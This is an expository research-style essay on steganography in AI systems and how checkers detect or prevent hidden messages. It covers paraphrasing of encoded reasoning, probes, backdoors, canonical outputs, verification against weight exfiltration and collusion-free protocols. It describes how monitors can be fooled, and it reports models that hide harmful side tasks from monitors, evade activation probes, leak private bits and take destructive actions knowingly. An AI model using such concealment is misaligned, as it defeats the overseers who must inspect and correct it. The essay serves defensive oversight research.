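The light paraphrase destroyed only the code in active and passive sentences. It barely changed the numbered and bulleted lists, even though a code in lists is the standard example of what the test should remove. The aggressive paraphrase disrupted the codes in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries. In one, it relabeled annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly.

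Either result of the test is therefore ambiguous. If the copies do equally well, there may have been no code, or both copies may have learned a code that survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphrasing may have removed a code or just useful content. Codes in the meaning, such as the choice of which facts to present as good, should survive any paraphrase that preserves the meaning. The steganographic gap revealed all six codes, because the receiver beat the sentinel by at least 26 percentage points on each.

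These experiments show that paraphrasing can fail, but they don't show that it did in Anthropic's tests. Anwar and colleagues planted their codes, whereas codes that emerge in training may be messier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also offer more ways to hide something than solutions to maths problems do. But a model might solve maths problems without a code and use one only when there is something to hide, which a test limited to maths would miss.

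The test also detects only codes that a fresh copy of the base model can learn from about 10,000 examples. It would miss a code that depends on a secret key, because neither copy could learn a pseudorandom function from the examples. Both would do equally well even if the original model relied on such a function. The steganographic gap avoids this problem by testing the original model, which has the key.

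Some commenters on Roger's post proposed paraphrasing the reasoning as the model produces it, so that the model never sees its own wording. Roger had tried this informally, and performance dropped. But just asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks also lowered performance, so the drop doesn't show that paraphrasing removed a code.

Training that penalises visible reasoning can teach models to encode it, as described earlier, and the models in these tests may also have had such training. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes to the system that calculated the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error also affected Opus 4.6. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Anthropic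 does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

### Inspecting the generator's computation

Cryptography protects a message only once the generator has encoded it. Before that, the message must exist somewhere in the generator's inputs, its computation or the software it runs. A checker that can read all of these has the same information as the generator, so the proof of undetectability does not apply to it.

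In the example with eight equally likely images, each masked bit ruled out four of them. A checker cannot detect this from the finished picture, but one that also sees the probabilities the generator used for this picture would immediately detect that half of the images had a probability of zero.

Christiano's approach to informed oversight relies on this kind of access. If the checker has to know everything the generator knows about the quality of its output, the generator must reveal any cryptographic information it uses. This is the key itself if the key is shared, or the message and the random numbers used to encrypt it if the generator used an outsider's public key. Rewarding the generator for such explanations creates its own bad incentives, so the checker would ideally extract the information directly from the computation.

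Detecting a message from inside the generator can be easy when the generator uses ordinary software. Claude Opus 4.6 built its undetectable steganography systems with programming tools, and developers who record a model's commands could read the program and the key. They would need to protect the record from the model and have a person or a system read it.

A model's written reasoning also shows part of its computation, but the model can leave things out. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a weaker model that monitors it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the harmful task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6.

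Anthropic makes a narrower claim about Mythos Preview. If the model's reasoning doesn't legibly mention a topic, any thinking about that topic probably happens within single passes through the network, each of which produces one small piece of text. This rules out long chains of steps in which each depends on the last. Writing filler such as "1 2 3" can help somewhat, but only with calculations that the model can do in parallel. If this is right, the model could not easily evaluate a strong pseudorandom function without writing down the steps or running software, either of which would leave traces that a checker could find.

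### Obfuscated computation

In the worst case, even complete access to the generator is not enough to detect a message. *Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. Suppose the generator contains an encoding program with the key built in. If that program were ideally obfuscated, a checker could learn nothing from its code that it could not learn by running it. Running it only produces pictures that look clean, even if the checker chooses the inputs, so the checker would be in the same position as the warden in the detection game.

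Requiring the generator to reveal its cryptographic information doesn't solve this, because an outsider could supply the program in obfuscated form and the generator would not have the key. Even if the generator handed over everything it had, the checker would get a program that it could run but not understand. The program would also have to choose the message, because the checker could read any message that the generator composed outside the program.

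This argument has limits. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that ideal obfuscation is impossible for some programs. Weaker forms are possible under widely accepted assumptions, but they are far too slow for practical use. However, some neural networks have a related property. AISI describes a 2022 construction by Goldwasser and colleagues that puts an undetectable *backdoor* into a network, which makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. The construction relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and works only for networks with a special mathematical structure. AISI lists the existence of a more general method as an open problem.

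People designed these constructions deliberately. Ordinary training would have to find something similar by accident, which seems unlikely given how much computation obfuscation requires. A cautious checker could reject any generator that contains calculations it cannot explain, but today this would rule out every large neural network.

### Probes for hidden messages

Researchers can search a network's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple statistical model they train to predict something from the numbers inside the network. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) applies probes to language models that have learned to take a secret from their instructions and encode it in 32 consecutive output tokens, one bit per token. If the checker knows the code, it can train a separate probe for each bit. If it doesn't, it can train probes to reconstruct the secret from the activity at all 32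 positions together.

The original model also has the secret in its instructions, so a probe might find it there even if the model isn't encoding anything. The paper therefore compares probe accuracy on the trained and original models, and treats significantly higher accuracy on the trained model as the sign of a code. In Ministral-8B, one of the models, the probes for single bits generally did worse when training had adjusted all of the model's weights.

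Even the probes for unknown codes need training examples with known secrets. Image detectors have the same weakness with unfamiliar hiding methods. An encoded bit must affect the generator's choice of words, so the network should contain some trace of it while making that choice. But if the generator has masked the bit with a key, developers without the key don't know which outputs contain a 0 and which a 1, so they can't label the examples to train a probe.

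It may be easier to look for the intention to hide something, because developers can create examples of it without knowing the code. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Mythos 5, it found signs that the model was aware of being tested even when its reasoning didn't mention this. The activity also indicated that the model recognised some reckless or destructive actions as transgressions while taking them. Neither finding involved a message to a receiver, but a generator that knowingly hides one might show similar signs.

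Models may also learn to evade such monitoring. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), a paper on detecting messages designed to escape detection, cites the 2025 paper *Neural Chameleons*, in which language models learned to evade unfamiliar monitors of their internal activity. Developers who include a probe's output in the reward would give the generator an incentive to learn the same evasion.

Developers who find a weak sign of hidden reasoning still have to confirm it. AISI suggests that it may be possible to get a model to occasionally translate its hidden reasoning into plain language, but expects many of these translations to be false accusations and lists filtering them out as an unsolved problem. Measuring the steganographic gap could help when a translation predicts behaviour. For example, if a passage is translated as an instruction to choose the left door, developers can give the passage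 to the receiver and see which door it chooses.

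## Restricting what an output can carry

An active checker can stop a hidden message without detecting it, by removing the choice that carries it. The idea goes back to a 1973 note by Butler Lampson, which Schroeder de Witt (2026) revisits in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. In Lampson's example, a customer gives confidential data to a program that performs a service. The program's owner must not learn the data but receives a copy of the bill, so the program can leak data to the owner through the exact amount. If the customer accepts anything from \$100.00 to \$100.99, for instance, the program can choose among 100 amounts, enough to encode 6.6 bits.

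If the customer calculates the bill and the owner only accepts or rejects it, the program cannot choose the amount. Lampson suspected that closing every such channel would often be impossible in practice. He suggested reducing the capacity of the remaining channels as far as possible while keeping the system useful.

### Two generators with the same messages

A passive checker can be very well informed and still miss a leak. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that can read private files and hands routine jobs to an agent in the cloud. In the paper's example, the assistant reads an incident report and tells the cloud agent which of 16 routes the incident should take. The report also contains a private bit that the cloud agent does not need.

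Each message consists of the route and one extra bit. All routes are equally likely, and so are both values of the private bit.

| | Honest generator | Leaking generator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bit | Random | Copy of the private bit |
| How often the extra bit is 1, on any route | 50% | 50% |
| Incidents routed correctly | All | All |
| Information about the report in each message | 4 bits | 5 bits |

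The copied bit looks like a coin toss to anyone who does not know the private bit, so even a checker given the exact distribution of honest messages and the true route of every incident cannot distinguish the two generators. This is a coupling, like the table of cats facing left and right, with the private bit in place of the masked message. The generator needs no key because the private bit is already random to the checker.

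Pandey and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is the normal case. The distribution of messages on each route determines how much they leak only if every route has either just one possible message or just one possible set of remaining private data.

A trusted record that pairs each message with the private bit behind it would help the checker tell the two generators apart. The honest generator's extra bit matches the private bit half the time, while the leaking generator's extra bit always matches. With one pair, the checker can identify the generator with 75% accuracy. The honest generator would match 20 times in a row only about once in a million. But the record also gives the checker the data that the assistant is supposed to protect.

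Even the record can't be used to detect a hidden message if the generator and receiver share a key. Suppose the generator masks the private bit with a fresh random bit that it shares with the receiver. The extra bit then matches the private bit half the time, as it does for the honest generator, but the receiver can still undo the mask and recover the private bit. The record shows only what someone without the key could learn from a message, which may be nothing.

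To test monitors in practice, Pandey and colleagues made a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, leak one private bit per message while routing invented incidents. The receiver got the bit right in all 8,192 test messages. Routing accuracy was 98.60%, compared with 98.90% for the honest model. Monitors based on the messages' structure, characters or predictability of wording had AUROC scores between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

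A monitor that knew this generator's exact rule could detect it, scoring 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. A second version, built to preserve the distribution of messages, leaked the right bit 97.7% of the time, and the same monitor scored only 0.540 on groups of 16. The informed monitor had relied partly on the honest model's own disclosures of private details, which appeared in 18.8% of its messages even though its instructions forbade them. In the balanced case that Pandey and colleagues analyse, the leak becomes harder to detect as honest messages reveal less.

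### Canonical outputs

The cloud agent acts only on the route, so nothing else in the message has to reach it. A *canonical output* is an output rewritten into a fixed form that keeps only what the task needs. Pandey and colleagues wrote a program that reads the route from each message and replaces the message with a fixed text for that route, or with "REJECT" if it finds no valid route. This leaves 17 possible messages. The program doesn't need the private data, a key, or a test for suspicious messages.

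The cloud agent's decision was the same before and after rewriting in all 57,344 comparisons, including those where the route was wrong. The receiver's success rate fell from 100% to 49.95%.

A different receiver could not have done much better. When the route is correct, the canonical message depends only on the incident's true route and adds nothing about the private bit, so only routing errors can leak it. If a share $\varepsilon$ of messages has the wrong route, and the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route, then

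$$\text{leak per message} \le 2\varepsilon$$

The leaking model misrouted 115 of 8,192 incidents, or 1.40%, so it could have leaked at most 0.028 bits per message. The proof covers every generator, including one that shares a key with the receiver. To leak half a bit per message, a generator would have to misroute at least a quarter of all incidents, which the people relying on it would notice.

The limit applies to a single message. If a secret stays the same for months, a generator could reveal it a little at a time through occasional errors. Developers also need to know the error rate, so they have to check some routes against the truth.

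How much useful information this measure removes depends on who reads the messages. The model's original messages included a short summary of the incident, which the canonical form deletes. The cloud agent ignored the summary, but a person handling the incident might have wanted it. Pandey and colleagues exclude tasks in which the recipient needs free text.

A checker that must keep an output's wording can still standardize its formatting. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) reports that this left no measurable capacity for hidden messages in invisible characters, look-alike letters or the order of labelled fields. Rounding the times at which messages were sent left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Closing the rest required releasing messages at a controlled pace, which delays some of them.

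A fixed format still leaves a generator to choose what to say. Tailor (2026) points out in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* that a generator can hide bits in its choice among acceptable plans, however strictly the checker controls how the generator writes the plan down.

### Random low-order bits

A picture has no short list of correct answers, but the checker can still replace the parts that viewers don't notice. If it overwrites every low-order bit with a fresh random bit, the receiver finds only those random bits there. Setting every low-order bit to zero works equally well. Either method changes the picture's appearance as little as hiding a message there does, but it also removes part of the generator's fingerprint, which some detectors of AI-generated images rely on.

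The overwriting has to be thorough. Suppose the checker only adds some noise, flipping each low-order bit with probability $p$. The capacity that remains per bit is

$$1 - p\log_2\frac{1}{p} - (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.25$ this is still 0.19 bits. For a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, which has 3,145,728 low-order bits, the totals are:

| Probability of flipping each bit | Remaining capacity of the image |
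|---|---|
| 0 | 3,145,728 bits |
| 0.25 | about 594,000 bits |
| 0.4 | about 91,000 bits |
| 0.49 | about 900 bits |
| 0.5 (the same as overwriting) | 0 |

A quarter of the bits in the second row are wrong, but the image can still carry 74 kilobytes without errors if the sender uses an error-correcting code. The simplest code repeats each message bit in many places, and the receiver takes a majority vote. With 101 copies of each bit, about 25 are wrong on average, and the vote fails only if at least 51 are wrong, which happens about once in 30 million votes. Repetition leaves room for only 31,000 message bits, but better codes come close to the limit of 594,000 bits.

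Mild alterations to an output, such as light noise or slight compression, reduce the maximum length of a hidden message but don't prevent shorter ones. The sender has to plan for these alterations, because they would break a fragile method such as basic rejection sampling.

Even complete overwriting removes only what was hidden in the overwritten bits. The sender can move to the next bit-plane, and the checker can overwrite that too, until the damage becomes visible. Other messages are not stored in any bit-plane. The image watermark by Gunn and colleagues, for example, usually survived strong JPEG compression. A generator could also encode a message in the direction a cat faces, the colour of its collar and the shape of the window behind it. Ten such choices with two options each can identify one of 1,000 missile silos.

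### Redrawing the picture

A checker can remove more hidden messages by having a diffusion model regenerate the picture, which erases those in the fine detail. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) notes that messages in the positions of objects survive this treatment. In its example, a box in one of four places in an image could encode one of four meeting times. To disrupt the message, an editing program has to move the box. If the program leaves traces where the box was, the receiver can tell that somebody interfered.

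A checker that does not know which object matters could change everything that is free to change. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) describes this procedure as an attack on watermarks. An attacker who can judge quality and make random changes alters the output repeatedly, keeping only versions that are as good as the original. Under the paper's assumptions, this random walk eventually removes any watermark without the key. An honest checker could use the same procedure against hidden messages.

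After enough steps of the random walk, however, the result depends very little on the picture the generator drew. The walk erases the picture's good features along with its hidden messages, keeping only the good features that the quality judge detects. The checker also needs enough computing power to make and judge many versions of each picture.

Reducing a cat picture to a canonical form would be even more drastic. If the task needs only "a cat", the checker can answer every request with the same stock picture, which carries no message but makes the generator pointless. With 16 stock pictures, the generator could choose the most suitable one for each request, but each choice could also carry up to four bits of a hidden message.

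### Paraphrasing text

For text, the usual counterpart to adding noise is to have another model paraphrase it. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives this. They hid random messages in answers to questions, had a weaker model paraphrase the answers, and counted how often a decoder recovered the whole message. If a 30-bit message survives one time in ten, for example, the capacity is about 2.5 bits per answer.

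With the most effective paraphrasing tested, none of the hiding methods got more than 3 bits through per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing worked better when the model saw the question and was told to keep only what was relevant to the answer. At 3 bits per kilobyte, the ten bits that identify a silo would need about 3.3 kilobytes, or roughly 550 words. The capacity estimate is somewhat too low because it treats a partly damaged message as completely lost.

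Roger and Greenblatt deliberately used a weaker model because a stronger one might decode the hidden message and preserve it. But a weaker model may fail to identify which changes are safe. In a computer program, for instance, it may be unable to determine whether two steps can be swapped, so it must either leave their order unchanged, along with any message that order carries, or risk breaking the program.

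Paraphrasing the messages between models can make them worse at their task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a test with ChatDev, a system in which language models work together to write software. Without paraphrasing, the models fully succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts at four small projects. The number of successes fell to four when another model paraphrased their messages, and to three when the paraphrasing took the context into account. The meaning of the paraphrased messages could still carry some hidden information.

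To limit the damage, developers might paraphrase only suspicious texts. But this brings back the need for detection, as Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, found with 104 messages hidden in the choice of synonyms:

- When they rewrote every text, the receiver could fully recover only one message.
- When they rewrote only texts flagged by a detector with few false alarms, the rewriting stopped only one message.
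- A more sensitive detector gave better protection but also led them to alter 35 of 104 clean texts.

A checker that rewrites everything accepts the cost on every text and does not depend on a detector.

### Randomness supplied by the checker

Canonical outputs and paraphrasing both reduce variety or detail. In principle, a checker can avoid that loss by making the random choices itself. In Taylor's second hash example, the generator is supposed to output 256 random bits, and the checker cannot tell whether it did. If the checker supplies the bits, it doesn't need to test whether they are random.

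An image generator is a program that turns a request and a random *seed* into a picture. If the checker picks the seed, runs the same program, and rejects any picture that differs from its own, each seed allows only one picture, though different seeds still give different pictures. The generator must not be able to get new seeds, since choosing among eight of them would let it hide up to three bits.

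Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) apply this to text in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They want to stop a thief who controls a company's server from smuggling out a language model's weights inside the model's answers. A second, trusted server recomputes each answer from the known seed. For one model, this cut the amount of data that could be hidden to less than 0.5% of what was possible without the check. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Recomputing an answer takes less server time than generating it, because the trusted server already has the whole text and can process it in parallel, typically at three to ten times the throughput.

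The channel does not close completely, because computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, so a checker that rejected every mismatch would reject a large share of honest work. Their method instead combines evidence over many answers, which catches faster leaks but can miss leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte of weights would take an extremely long time to leak, but a 128-bit key would take only about 4,300 tokens.

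A more basic limit of recomputation is that it can reveal tampering with a trusted generator but cannot show that the generator deserves trust. Rinberg and colleagues point out that their method does not protect against a model that leaks its weights as part of its intended behaviour. If the generator's weights make it draw a cat facing left to send a 0, the checker's copy will draw the same cat, and the two pictures will match.

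The Arbital entry expresses doubt about using provable randomness beyond the hash task. One reason to share that doubt is that nobody can specify how an essay or a plan must depend on the seed without already having the judgement that the generator is supposed to provide.

One compromise lets the generator propose acceptable outputs and uses a public random number to pick one. In the earlier example with eight images, this works if the generator must propose all eight. If it can leave some out, it can propose only A, D, F and G to send a 0, and the receiver will read a 0 whichever image is picked. To detect omissions, the checker would need the complete list of acceptable outputs, which it doesn't have for most tasks.

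Tailor's system uses public randomness for such ties and requires a mathematical proof that each message followed the rules. Producing full proofs took a median of 27.5 seconds per message. When the system required proofs for only a sample of messages, messages outside the sample took less than a millisecond. Proving that a large language model computed its text correctly is far slower. Rinberg and colleagues cite hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

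### Collusion-free protocols

Cryptographers had already concluded that prevention can succeed where detection fails. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) wanted people to be able to play poker over a network without a trusted dealer, and without two cheats using the game's messages to tell each other their cards. But secure protocols need randomness, and a player who makes random choices can hide messages in them that nobody can detect.

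Their solution separates the randomness from the secrets:

1. In the first phase, before anyone has cards, the players make all the random choices that the protocol will need. Cheats can hide messages in this phase, but they know nothing yet that they could not have told each other before the game.
2. In the second phase, the players receive cards and play. At each step, a player's move in the game allows exactly one valid protocol message, and everyone can verify it. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

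Cheaters could still agree on their "random" choices in advance. To prevent this, each player receives unpredictable numbers from the others in sealed physical envelopes at the end of the first phase. Lepinski and colleagues prove that some games have no solution without a private channel of this kind.

The method also requires a finite game in which all players can see every action. It works for poker if everyone sees which cards a player exchanges. If the others learn only how many cards the player exchanges, no collusion-free protocol exists. The method does not prevent signals in the play, such as an odd bet with an agreed meaning, or signals outside the protocol, such as a cough or a well-timed pause.

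For a generator of cat pictures, the choice of picture is like a player's choice of bet. A collusion-free protocol could remove every free choice in how the generator encodes and sends the file, but the generator would still choose what to draw. The method therefore suits tasks with few legitimate choices, and it requires a rigid procedure that stops at the first irregular message.

### Reverse firewalls

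A *reverse firewall*, which Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) introduced in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, protects the user from a computer that somebody may have tampered with. It sits between the computer and the network and alters outgoing messages so that they cannot leak anything. It does this without holding any of the user's secrets.

In Simmons's one-bit channel, for example, a firewall that could produce both of the sender's ciphers would forward one at random. The recipient would still get the visible message but not the hidden bit. The firewall adds randomness, while collusion-free protocols remove the freedom to choose. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz show how to convert any cryptographic protocol into an equivalent one with a firewall that prevents leaks to an eavesdropper. Users can also put several firewalls in a row and are safe if at least one works correctly.

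A collusion-free protocol would not meet the standards of a reverse firewall, because a computer that already holds secrets could leak them during the first phase. But a reverse firewall needs someone to run an extra machine that has not been tampered with. Research on reverse firewalls continues, and *Guarding the Signal* (2025) applies them to secure messaging.

Reverse firewalls barely reduce the usefulness of cryptographic messages, because many different ciphertexts stand for the same content and a simple calculation can turn one into another chosen at random. Nobody has such a calculation for pictures or essays, and two pictures of a cat are rarely equivalent in every respect that matters to the person who asked for one. The random walk in *Watermarks in the Sand* approximates a random choice among equivalents, but its accuracy is limited by how well its judge can assess quality.

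### How much harm a small leak can do

Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting how many bits an output can leak does not by itself limit the harm, so even a small remaining capacity may matter. An ordinary faulty program might leak an arbitrary fragment of a customer's file. Two capable AI systems that share common knowledge could use the same capacity to send the most damaging fact in the file, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis. If both systems can guess which fact that is, one bit is enough to send it.

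A useful system can have no capacity for hidden messages if its task has one correct answer that somebody other than the generator can recognise or compute. An error-free router with canonical outputs still makes every routing decision and leaks nothing beyond the route, and Lampson's customer can calculate the bill. Schroeder de Witt also holds that capacity cannot be reduced to zero in a system that remains useful, which is too strong as a general rule. The argument assumes a customer who can only tell whether the bill is roughly plausible, and a checker of pictures, essays or plans is usually in that position.

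For such tasks, the acceptable capacity depends on the size of the secret. Stealing a terabyte of model weights requires leaking trillions of bits, so slowing the leak by a factor of 200 may make the theft pointless. The same reduction would barely protect a diagnosis, because at 0.03 bits per token, leaking one bit takes only about 33 tokens, or two sentences.
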